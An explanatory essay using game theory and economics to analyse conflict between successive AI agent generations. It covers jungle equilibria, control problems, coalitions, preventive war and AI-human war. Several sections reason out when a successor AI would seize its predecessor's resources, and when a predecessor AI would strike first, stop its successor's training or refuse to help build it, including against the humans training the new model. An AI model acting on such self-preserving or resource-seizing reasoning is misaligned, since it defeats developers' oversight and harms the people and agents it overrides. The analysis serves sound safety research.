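# Conflict between successive AI agents of growing power, and whether they can avoid it

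## What it means for one AI agent to succeed another

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Companies replace such agents with more capable ones several times a year, and AI agents now do part of the work of building their replacements. Conflict can follow when each new agent is more powerful than the last and has a different goal. The newer agent may use its greater power to take what the older one holds. The older agent may expect this and try to prevent it, by refusing to help build the newer one or by attacking while it is still strong enough. Similar conflicts arise between human generations, and between rising and declining states.

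Humans are the first agents in this succession, and much of the writing on the subject is about how they will fare once they are no longer the strongest. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid conflict. One is for successors to keep their predecessor's goals. Another is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a generational contract, in which stronger agents continue to devote some of their resources to the values of their weaker ancestors.

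### Terms

A generation is one agent, or one cohort of agents of similar power, in a sequence ordered by arrival. A cohort is more realistic because companies run many copies of a useful model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Thousands of copies with the same abilities and goals count as one generation.

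In any pair, the predecessor is the earlier, weaker agent and the successor is the later, stronger one. The predecessor need not have created the successor.

A successor overrides its predecessor if, without the predecessor's consent, it takes the predecessor's resources or undoes what the predecessor wanted. Suppose an older agent runs 100 servers to preserve an archive of books. A newer agent would override it by seizing the servers, or by leaving them alone and erasing the archive, since the older agent's goal was to preserve the books. Buying the servers at a price the older agent accepts would not be an override. But consent is harder to judge when the agents' abilities are far apart. A clever enough agent could talk a less capable one into almost any sale, and it is not obvious how such a sale differs from theft.

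The growth factor, written g, is the power or resources of a generation divided by those of the generation before it. If the first generation has 100 servers and g is 3, the next three generations have 300, 900 and 2,700. The first then owns only 2.5% of the 4,000 servers, although nobody has taken any from it. Falling behind in this way makes override easier, but it is not itself override.

### Tools from economics and game theory

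A utility function gives each possible outcome a score, and the agent picks the action that leads to the highest score. The archive agent might score an outcome by the number of books that survive. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's score by its probability and adds the results, so an even chance of saving 1,000 books or none scores 500.

This picture treats the agent as separate from the world, like a person playing a video game through a controller. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is inside the world it acts on and consists of parts that it, or somebody else, can change. The simplification causes problems in the case of succession, because an agent that rewrites or replaces itself is changing the thing that does the choosing. The paper lists open problems but offers no finished substitute, so the simple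 picture remains the usual starting point.

Returns describe how utility changes with resources. An agent with linear returns values each extra server as much as the last. With diminishing returns, each extra server is worth less, perhaps because the most precious books are already safe. Suppose an agent must choose between a deal that gives it 40 servers for certain and a fight that gives it an even chance of all 100 or nothing. An agent with linear returns values the fight at 50 and the deal at 40, so it fights. An agent whose utility is the square root of its servers values the fight at 5, which is half the square root of 100, and the deal at about 6.3, so it takes the deal.

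The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a benefit one period later. Suppose an agent can give up 10 servers today to get 12 next year. It accepts if its δ is 0.9, because the future servers are worth 10.8 to it now, but refuses if its δ is 0.8, because they are worth only 9.6. Even a patient agent has reason to act as if its δ were lower if it expects somebody to seize its property before next year.

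An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose a predecessor and a successor each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a utility of 5. If both arm, each gets 3, because weapons cost money. If only one arms, it gets 6 and the other gets 1. Each agent does better by arming, whether the other stays unarmed (6 rather than 5) or arms (3 rather than 1), so in equilibrium both arm and get 3. Both would prefer the peaceful outcome, but an agent that disarms alone drops from 3 to 1.

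### Four routes of succession

So far, developers have mostly handled succession themselves. A company trains a new model, moves its users over and retires the old one. The older model can't veto the company's decision, and any influence it has comes from how it behaves while it is still running. The company can keep both models in service, and retirement may not be final, because the file containing a model's parameters can be kept after the model is retired. Several generations may also overlap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026.

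An agent can also build a new agent. In this case the older agent does have a choice, at least in principle, and it normally continues to exist alongside its successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe the odd balance of power that results. The builder holds all the power in the sense that it decides exactly which successor to make, but this advantage lasts only until it switches the successor on. In another sense the successor holds all the power, because it is so much more intelligent.

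Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent may also create another agent by accident. If it searches through a rich enough space of possible solutions, it may find one that is itself an agent, with its own aims and an incentive to look obedient. Even a helper created deliberately can have the wrong goal. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world decides that it needs money and creates a sub-agent that wants only money.

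Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the full version of this route, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, recursive self-improvement. When humans are still involved, much depends on who is in charge. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes AI that is used as an input in making better AI from AI that controls how its successors develop. Only the controlling AI has an acknowledged say in what its successor will want, though an AI that writes the code and runs the experiments presumably has opportunities to influence the result.

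People and AI already share the work of developing AI. Anthropic's blog post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular public figures on this. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reports. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not reach the sixth level, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic produced the rating itself, largely using Claude. Claude studied how the company carries out about 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. METR,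 a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check on November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control, The Indian Express reports. The size of the effect is open to dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord gets about 1.4 from the same scores after allowing for one unusually large training run, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

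An agent may also modify itself. It chooses the change, so it has as much say as an agent can have. The older version normally stops existing when the newer one starts, so no predecessor is left to take resources from. The agent's goals are still at stake. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that keeps finding ways to improve itself can be sure that it will not alter its original goals along the way. An agent could guard against this by leaving an unmodified copy running as a check, but then a predecessor and a successor would again exist side by side, with the ordinary dispute over resources.

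Finally, a stronger agent may come from another company or country. The older agent has no say in this unless it can stop the other project by persuasion or force. The two coexist from the moment the newcomer appears. An agent that builds its successor can try to give it similar goals, and an agent that modifies itself starts from the goals it has, but a rival has no obligation to the older agent and may have unrelated goals. The older agent may also learn of the rival late, with little time to prepare or propose terms.

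### Hanson's reply to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that, barring disaster or a concerted effort to stop it, machines would within centuries exceed the cleverest human in intelligence by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He saw four possible outcomes for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves and probably give up their biology to do it. He favoured integration. The economist Robin Hanson replied that neither the prospect nor the worry is special to intelligent machines, and gave a general account of why successive generations quarrel.

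He thought that extrapolating from past growth was enough to support this prospect, without any particular theory of how machines come to improve themselves. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years among foragers and about every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months or less.

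He argued that the worry consists of two old conflicts. Generations alive at the same time compete for natural and social resources. Children start out at the mercy of their elders, but the elders later have a weak bargaining position, because their own capacity falls with age and later generations tend to start with more. In the extreme case, the young exterminate the old. Humans mostly avoid this, partly through an evolved sympathy for infants and elderly kin, which has failed in severe shortages, and partly by saving for retirement. In rich countries, even strangers usually honour the promises that retirement depends on, though fraud, taxes and inflation reduce their value.

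The other conflict is over how younger generations behave. Older generations want younger ones to remember them and to stay loyal to their religion, nation, customs or morals. Younger ones drift away from these or adapt to new circumstances, and most people who lived a few centuries ago would dislike much of what their descendants have become. While both generations are alive, they can bargain over this as they bargain over property. After the older one dies, it can influence the younger one only through indoctrination, whose effect decays quickly, or through conditional bequests, which courts seldom enforce because they disfavour control by "dead hands".

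Chalmers feared that people would compete with machines over objects of value, which is a conflict over resources, and that a powerful AI would have the wrong values, which is a conflict over behaviour. Hanson concluded that such conflicts are generic, and that anyone with something new to add should show where the machine case differs. His remedy was to strongly enforce contracts for retirement and bequest.

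He did concede some differences. Longer lives or faster growth could put more generations in the world at once and widen the gaps in capacity between them. Generations thirty years apart have a g of 4 if capacity doubles every fifteen years, but generations only one year apart have a g of 16 if it doubles every three months. Two other differences might soften the conflict. Copying minds directly, instead of raising them from infancy, could keep the values of new generations closer to those of old ones, and explicit, transparent values would make indoctrination easier and more reliable. But the goals of present AI models, so far as they have any, are not transparent, because they lie in billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read with confidence.

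Hanson is right about the structure of the dispute, but that does not settle how severe it gets. Several things that restrain conflict between human generations may be missing between AI agents. Parents and children evolved some feeling for each other because the species could not have lasted without it, but no such history shaped an AI agent's attitude to the model before it. Human elders also have about twenty years to shape a new generation while it is weaker than they are, whereas a new model may be stronger than its predecessor on the day its training ends. Finally, people die, so an heir who wants the house can usually wait for it. A program does not age, so an older agent's claim on its servers may never lapse by itself, in which case a successor that wants them cannot get them by waiting.

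## Why a stronger successor would override its predecessor

A successor that wants its predecessor's servers can buy them, take them or do without. Economists mostly study buying, and they assume that people start out with property and that somebody enforces their ownership. An AI agent with a much stronger successor may have nobody to enforce its ownership, so a better place to start is a model in which agents own only what they can defend.

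### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes such a model, with a fixed stock of goods and a group of agents whose ranking from strongest to weakest is known to all. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without any loss to itself. Each agent has its own preferences and a limit on how much it can consume. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent could get a bundle it prefers by combining its own goods with those of one weaker agent, or with those that nobody holds.

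There is an equilibrium in which the strongest agent picks its favourite goods from the whole stock, the next strongest picks from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. No agent can improve on its share, because anything it would still prefer belongs to a stronger agent. If three agents have room for one house each and all prefer the hill to the valley and the valley to the swamp, the strongest gets the hill and the weakest gets the swamp, regardless of where they lived before. In a line of increasingly powerful AI generations, the newest would choose first.

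Under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, there is only one such equilibrium. In *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) showed that slightly weaker assumptions allow others, and traced this to the rule that an agent takes from one weaker agent at a time. A powerful AI could presumably take from several at once.

Power in this model can be nonviolent. Piccione and Rubinstein mention charm, persuasion and the seniority that gets someone the best space in an office car park. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) restate the model in a chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle* and likewise count rank and rhetoric as forms of power. Rubinstein adds that a weaker agent may hand over its goods without resisting if both sides know who would win. A successor could therefore override its predecessor without a visible struggle.

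Piccione and Rubinstein also proved that the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense: no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This is a weak test, because giving everything to an agent that always wants more also passes it. In *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) compare the jungle with a market and find that, if people's occupations are the same in both, only the market also maximises the total value they get from the goods. Suppose a server is worth 1 to a successor and 10 to its predecessor. In a market, the predecessor could pay 5 to keep it, and both would gain. In the jungle, the successor takes it, because no enforceable payment could change its mind. This missed gain is one reason to look for ways to bargain over shares.

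Carbajal and colleagues also found that identical people who don't yet know how they will rank in the jungle all do at least as well in the market. A successor usually knows that it is the stronger agent, so this finding gives it little reason to prefer the market.

Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without the limit on consumption the strongest agent would get everything, a case they call "uninteresting". They defend the limit by pointing out that people can only eat and use so much, although they don't claim that people have a limited desire for wealth. An AI agent doesn't eat, and a goal such as making as many copies of something as possible has no natural stopping point.

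### Gans's three conditions

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans uses the jungle model to study a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Gans puts one AI, which starts with no resources, among humans who differ in strength. Unlike the original model, his lets a strong agent take from any number of weaker ones.

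His Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is stronger than every human and would still have some use for one more unit of resources if it already had all of them. The only equilibrium is then the one in which the AI has everything, because it would want anything left in human hands and could take it. This holds even if the AI dislikes nobody and the humans aren't helpless. The AI's margin of strength doesn't matter either. In this model, a successor with a growth factor of 1.01 takes as much as one with a growth factor of 1,000.

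Gans then defines a control problem, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of making sure that a superintelligent AI will not harm the people who build it. It arises for an agent that can switch on an AI if three things are true:

- The agent and the AI have different interests.
- The AI wants more resources than the agent, and everybody of equal or lower strength, hold in total.
- The AI is more powerful than the agent.

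The agent that switches on an AI can itself be an AI, so the definition applies at every step of a succession. Gans uses this to argue that an AI would refuse to build a power-seeking successor.

In one example, there are three agents called Old, Middle and New. Old has 100 servers and a strength of 1. Middle has 300 servers and a strength of 2. New has no servers and a strength of 3, and wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can. Middle, which doesn't care about pi, switches New on. New wants more than the 400 servers that Old and Middle hold, so all three conditions are met, and New ends up with all 400.

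If only New's goals changed, to match Middle's exactly, it could still take the servers, but Middle would have no reason to object. If only its strength changed, to 1.5, it couldn't take anything from Middle, though Old would have two stronger agents to worry about.

If New wanted only 350 servers, Gans's definition would no longer count this as a control problem, because 350 is less than 400. But Middle could still lose most of its servers. New could take all 300 of Middle's servers and 50 of Old's, and Middle could then seize Old's last 50, leaving Middle with a sixth of what it had and Old with nothing. Gans's definition covers only cases in which the agent loses everything, but a predecessor can lose a lot in other cases too.

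The requirement that the agents have different interests is also crude, because any difference satisfies it, however small. An agent that wanted to preserve an archive of books would lose little to a successor that wanted to preserve a slightly different selection, but it would lose everything to one that wanted the disks for something else. Gans discusses a model by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets humans keep its off-switch because it shares their interests and they sometimes know something it doesn't. Gans points out that this solves the problem by removing the conflict of interests. The model therefore doesn't help a predecessor whose successor already wants something else.

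### Successors with limited wants

Bostrom argued, and Gans repeats, that an agent that wants to make a million paperclips and then stop might not be much safer than one that wants as many as possible. An agent that reasons with probabilities can never be certain that it has finished, because it may have miscounted, so it makes more in case it has fallen short. If its goal is exactly a million, it can keep spending resources on better ways to count. It has no other use for the resources, so even a tiny doubt is reason enough to take more.

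This argument depends heavily on the assumption that taking carries no risk. Suppose finishing the job is worth 1 to the agent, and it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. Seizing its predecessor's servers can then gain it at most a millionth. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predecessor would wreck the finished work while defending itself, the agent's expected loss is about a thousand times the most it could gain. Limited wants therefore give the predecessor real protection if taking carries some small risk, but only weak protection in the jungle, where it carries none.

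Diminishing returns don't by themselves limit how many servers an agent wants. Each extra server adds less than the last but still adds something, so the agent will take every server if it loses nothing by doing so.

A successor may also want little for now because it can't use most of what its predecessor holds. A paperclip factory needs metal, so it has no use for a forest. But Gans points out that an AI could spend resources researching how to use other materials. In his model, it keeps investing until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit of resources usable, or until nothing is left to use. An older model that runs on outdated chips is therefore safe only until a newer model finds a use for them.

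### When taking is costly

Gans next drops the assumption that the AI can gain power without spending resources. The AI now starts with no strength, and each step up takes at least as many resources as the last. Each step lets it take what the next strongest agents hold, and it stops when another step would use more than it brought in. His Proposition 2 shows that the AI will reach the top and take everything if every step brings in more than it uses.

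Suppose three older agents hold 100, 300 and 900 servers, from weakest to strongest. A new agent must use up resources equivalent to 20 servers to beat the weakest, another 150 to beat the next, and another 1,000 to beat the strongest. It would gain a net 80 servers from the first step and 150 from the second but lose 100 on the third, so it stops there and the strongest agent survives. If the last step took only 600, the new agent would take everything. The two weaker agents lose their servers either way. The resources needed to take servers protect agents that are hard to beat relative to what they own, and the oldest generation is usually the easiest to beat.

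The new agent must also be able to take each step using only the resources it already has. If it starts with none, its first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI starts by persuading humans or trading services with them. In practice, a company that wants to use its new model will give it servers on the first day.

An attack can also fail, a risk that Gans leaves out. Suppose a successor with linear returns holds 900 servers, its predecessor holds 100, and the successor would lose everything if it attacked and failed. It will attack only if the chance of failure is below 10%, because at 10% the expected result is the 900 servers it already has. A successor with 9,900 servers would attack only if the chance were below 1%, because it would be risking far more for the same 100 servers. With square-root utility, these limits are about half as high. A large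 growth factor therefore makes a successor less willing to gamble for its predecessor's property, but it presumably also makes failure less likely, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

### Successors that profit from their predecessors

Perhaps a successor would gain more by keeping its predecessor working than by robbing it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson makes this case for humans who face a far stronger AI that cares nothing for their welfare. Thompson works through several situations, each worse for the humans than the last. If humans lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI trades with them. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI takes less so that they will stay.

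The argument from encompassing interest applies when humans can neither punish the AI nor leave. Thompson takes it from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who controls everything his subjects produce loses income if he leaves them too little to go on producing. In Thompson's model, humans make zinc, which the AI wants for paperclips. The AI can steal all the zinc now for a large payoff S, but humans then lose their reason to make much more, so it gets only a small payoff s in every later period. Alternatively, it can tax them for a moderate payoff T in every period.

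With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. The left side is the discounted loss of output from stealing, and the right side is the immediate gain. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes whenever δ is at least about 0.78. Taxing is worth 300 and stealing 190 when δ is 0.9, but if δ falls to 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 110.

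Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. He also warns that trying to make AI safer by having it care only about the short term could backfire, because an impatient AI would steal.

That warning is a problem for his argument when it is applied to successive generations of AI. A newer program may replace even a patient AI within months. If the AI with a δ of 0.9 sees a 30% chance in each period that a successor will take over and end its income, it should act as if its δ were 0.63, a level at which it steals. It might still tax if it expected its successor to share its goals and keep collecting the tax.

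The model also assumes that nobody can use the humans' resources better than the humans themselves, so after the theft the AI gets only what discouraged humans produce. Suppose instead that the AI takes over the mines and runs them itself, for a payoff of 40 in every later period. At a δ of 0.9, stealing is then worth 460, against 300 for taxing. Stealing is now better at every value of δ, and a more patient AI gains more from it.

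Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might be better than humans at making zinc, but doing so would take its attention from more valuable work. This argument works if the AI's attention is scarce. But a program can copy itself, and then the scarce resources are the chips and electricity the copies need, some of which the predecessor is using. If an older model produces 30 units a year on 100 servers and a newer model could produce 90 on the same servers, the newer one has a strong reason to take them over. Humans are somewhat safer because they need food rather than chips and electricity, though farms also use land and energy.

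Even if the argument works, it leaves the predecessor badly off. Thompson calls taxation a kind of theft, since humans get nothing in return, and says slavery fits the same model. Taxation is still override on a limited scale, and it protects only what is useful to the successor, which may include nothing the predecessor cared about.

He suggests that the AI might choose to limit how much it takes, for instance by fixing a tax rate, so that humans would invest more. That would help both sides, but no one would be there to enforce the limit, so the AI would need a continuing reason to respect it.

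In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans then refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. The AI pays if it is patient enough and otherwise ignores them, since Thompson assumes that stealing so little isn't worth the effort. But that assumption fails if the AI wants the land they live on. An AI predecessor may also find it harder than humans do to withhold its work, because a successor with its files could try to retrain it or run a more willing copy.

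### Predecessors that act together

Piccione and Rubinstein's basic jungle model excludes coalitions, as does Gans's, so every agent defends itself alone. This matters a lot for successive generations of agents, because several weak generations may together be stronger than the newest.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, asked which group ends up in control when nobody can make binding political promises. In their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and the ruling coalition decides who gets the resources. To rule, a coalition must be strong enough to beat any challenger. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no group inside it can throw out the rest and then hold on to power itself.

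Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all survive. The two weaker agents have a combined power of 7, which is enough to oust the strongest, but the agent with 4 could then oust the agent with 3. The agent with 3 foresees this and refuses to join. Every other pair fails for the same reason, because the weaker member would be ousted next. No agent can win alone either, because none has more than half of the total power. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest agent outweighs the other two combined and takes everything.

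Their theorem covers groups of any size, provided that no two coalitions have the same power. A single agent is always self-enforcing. A larger group is self-enforcing, and everybody stays, if no smaller self-enforcing group within it holds more than half of its power. Otherwise, the least powerful subgroup that meets both conditions rules. Members share resources in proportion to their power, so each gets a larger share when the coalition's total power is smaller.

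The following calculations apply Acemoglu and colleagues' rule to successive generations of AI agents. They were not writing about AI and did not make these calculations themselves. If power grows by a factor of 1.5 with each generation, three generations have powers of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The older two together outweigh the newest, by 2.5 to 2.25, and all three survive, as in the case of 3, 4 and 5. With a growth factor of 2, the powers are 1, 2 and 4, and the newest takes everything. The dividing line is a growth factor of about 1.62.

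With a growth factor of 1.5, a fourth generation would have a power of 3.375. The oldest three would hold 4.75 of the total of 8.125. They are stable among themselves, so they can oust the newcomer without any of them fearing that it will be next. The theorem gives the same result, because the self-enforcing majority with the least power prevails, and the only other one is the newest three, with 7.125. The two middle generations belong to both groups and get a larger share of the resources with the oldest. The one with a power of 2.25, for example, gets 47% in that group and 32% in the other.

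Any newcomer to a stable group sets off a conflict of this kind. Either the group has more power and can expel the newcomer, or the newcomer has more and can take everything. As long as a simple majority of power is enough to win, the group and the newcomer can't all stay.

The outcome doesn't change smoothly with the growth factor. The table assumes that all the generations are present before any of them acts.

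| Growth factor | Three generations | Four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | All survive | The oldest three oust the newest |
| 1.7 | The newest takes everything | All survive |
| 2 | The newest takes everything | The newest takes everything |

If each generation is 1.7 times as powerful as the last, the newest of four has slightly less than half of the total power. The other three could oust it together, but the strongest of them would then have more power than the remaining two combined, so those two refuse to help. If each generation is at least twice as powerful as the last, the newest has more power than all its predecessors combined, however many there are. For example, with powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first four add up to 15.

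A coalition also doesn't always protect its weakest potential member. With five generations and a growth factor of 1.5, the middle three hold 7.125 of about 13.19 units of power, enough to oust both the newest and the oldest. They have good reason to exclude the oldest, because if it joined them, the three weakest members could turn on the strongest. Humans, as the first generation, might be excluded in this way.

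These results depend on each generation's power staying fixed. In the earlier example of four generations, each 1.5 times as powerful as the one before, the oldest three can oust the fourth. If a fifth generation then arrives with a power of 5.06, it exceeds their combined 4.75 and takes everything. But if power consists mostly of servers, the three would have captured the fourth generation's share when they ousted it. They would then have 8.125 and could oust the fifth as well.

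The outcome also depends on the share of power needed to win, which Acemoglu and colleagues allow to be higher than half. Suppose attackers need 60% and there are three generations, each twice as powerful as the last. The newest has only 57% of the power, so it can't win alone, and all three survive. Anything that makes defence easier than attack therefore helps the older generations.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption, when applied to AI, is that the power of several agents adds up. This is true of servers and money but often not of skill, since three beginners who consult each other will still lose to a chess master. If a successor's advantage lies in planning, persuasion or breaking into computers, the sum of its predecessors' power overstates what they can do together.

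Weak agents must also know how strong everybody is and agree on whom to oust before the newcomer acts, and the theorem assumes they do. It also assumes that agents can't make binding promises. A newcomer that could guarantee one of the older generations a share might easily split the coalition. Finally, the older generations must be running at the same time. If a company shuts down each model when it releases the next, the newcomer faces no coalition.

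## Why a predecessor might strike first or refuse to build a successor

A predecessor that expects its successor to override it can attack while it still has a fair chance of winning. If the successor doesn't exist yet and the predecessor is supposed to help build it, it can refuse to help.

### Why the two may fail to make a deal

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two agents dispute 100 servers, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. Each would get 40 on average by fighting, so both would rather split the servers evenly and get 50. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that rational states have such deals under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can explain why they fight anyway. One is private information, which means that each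 side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but one of them will later gain by breaking it.

Successive agents are prone to commitment problems because their relative strength changes. A successor can promise its predecessor half the servers forever, but once it is much stronger, it can demand most of them back, and no court will stop it. The predecessor can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to it even when it is made.

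### A model of the preventive attack

A preventive attack is an attack by an agent that expects to be weaker later. Suppose a data centre produces 1 unit of useful work per period, which a predecessor and its successor must divide. If they fight, the winner gets the data centre for good, but the fight permanently destroys a share d of its output. The predecessor would win a fight now with probability p, but from the next period on it would win with a lower probability p′.

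A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ). Attacking now is therefore worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the predecessor.

If the predecessor waits, the most that the successor can give it this period is the whole unit of output. From the next period on, the successor will offer only just enough to prevent a fight, which is worth p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) at that point and δ times as much today. The predecessor attacks if

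p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − d)(p − δp′) > 1 − δ.

The left side is what the predecessor loses by letting its chance pass, and the right side is the most the successor can give it in return. Both are expressed as a steady income per period.

Suppose δ is 0.9, d is 0.2, and the predecessor's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The left side is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.09) = 0.408 and the right side is 0.1, so the predecessor attacks. It would attack even if fighting destroyed 80% of the output. If its chance fell only to 0.58, the left side would be 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.522), or about 0.062, which is less than 0.1, so there would be peace.

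In the first case, attacking is worth 4.8 to the predecessor and leaves the successor with an expected 3.2, so both would do better with a permanent equal split, which would be worth 5 to each. But by the next period, fighting would be worth only 0.8 to the predecessor, so the successor could cut the predecessor's income from 0.5 to 0.08 per period. To make up for this in advance, the successor would have to give the predecessor 4.08 units now, but the data centre produces only 1 per period.

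The speed of the change matters more here than its size. If the predecessor's chance fell from 0.6 to 0.1 in seven equal steps, one per period, the predecessor would not attack, because the successor could cover each period's loss out of that period's output. With six steps, the first fall would be slightly too large to cover, so the predecessor would attack at the start.

Patience makes an attack more likely. With a δ of 0.99 instead of 0.9, even the small fall from 0.6 to 0.58 leads to an attack, because the left side is about 0.021 and the right side is 0.01. One period's output does little to make up for that fall when an agent cares nearly as much about every later period. Thompson argued that a patient successor would rather tax its predecessor than rob it, but the same reasoning implies that a patient predecessor is more willing to attack its successor.

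A predecessor that is already weak does not attack in this model. With a δ of 0.9 and a d of 0.2, an agent whose chance of winning is below 12.5% keeps the peace even if that chance is about to fall to zero, because the successor can offer it enough to make peace worth more than fighting. The dangerous time is therefore before the successor has pulled far ahead. For AI, that may mean before the successor exists, since a new model may start out stronger than the old one. The predecessor's opponent is then whoever is training the new model, and the predecessor would attack by stopping the project.

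The successor could also escape the problem by handing over durable assets that it can't later take back, such as servers. A single transfer would compensate the predecessor for many periods and slow the successor's rise. But it is doubtful that a much stronger agent can ever put something beyond its own reach.

### AI and humans as the two sides

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this kind of reasoning to humans and AI systems that have different goals and roughly human-level abilities. Humans are the declining side, because he expects AI to gain strength in three ways. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Larger models also sometimes suddenly show abilities that smaller versions showed almost no sign of. And AI may increasingly improve AI, so that each gain speeds up the next.

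Steady, predictable improvement could resemble the fall from 0.6 to 0.58 in the model above, while a sudden new ability could resemble the fall to 0.1. Goldstein likewise thinks sudden shifts are among the most dangerous. He cites research on past wars, which found that a rapid shift also leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach a compromise. One of his examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring a weapon that would have changed the balance of power.

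The rising side may also strike first if it has reason to think that its opponent is about to attack and that striking first would help. Without such a reason, the rising side in the model would normally prefer to wait, since its position improves every period.

Some compromises shift power. Goldstein gives the example of a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself. If humans allow it to improve a little, they become a little weaker in the next round of bargaining, when it can ask for more. An agreement over an off-switch shifts power towards humans, because an AI that accepts one gives up some of its ability to resist later demands. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. The model supports this if the cap can hold, because it would turn one large fall in power into several small ones. However, the stronger side would still have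 to accept the cap, even though it gains the most from breaking it.

Goldstein also thinks private information is an unusually serious problem here. Suppose the declining side puts its chance of winning at 60%, the rising side puts the declining side's chance at only 30%, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The declining side then expects to get 48% of the total by fighting, and the rising side expects 56%. No division can give both sides what they expect, because the shares add up to more than 100%. If they agreed on the odds, the shares would add up to only 80%, leaving plenty of room for a deal. Goldstein gives three reasons they might not agree: a score on an AI benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, there has never been a war of this kind, and some people may not believe an AI could win at all.

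Two AI agents might be better at judging each other's capabilities. A successor that can inspect its predecessor's files should have a good idea of what the predecessor can do. But the predecessor, which is the one deciding whether to attack, will probably find it much harder to judge its successor.

If fighting starts, Goldstein worries that it will escalate. He models this as a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both limited war and total war are equilibria. Human enemies have often settled on limited war by using focal points, options that stand out to both sides without discussion, such as a river, a national border or the line between civilians and soldiers. These work best when each side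 has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so it would gain nothing from a promise to spare them.

Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory of their own, and increasing trade so that both have more to lose. The problem should be smaller between two AI agents than between an AI and humans. Both agents have stored parameters, for example, so a rule against deleting them would protect each in the same way.

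None of this applies when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills: the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, so it has no reason to bargain. This is the situation in Piccione and Rubinstein's model of the jungle.

### Whether clever agents would avoid conflict

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether agents clever enough to fight a war might also be clever enough to avoid one. It calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. Costly conflict would persist among advanced AIs only if they lacked the abilities needed to avoid it, such as the ability to make binding commitments or to prove private information to each other. In the model above, a successor that could verifiably commit to an equal split would remove the predecessor's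 reason to attack.

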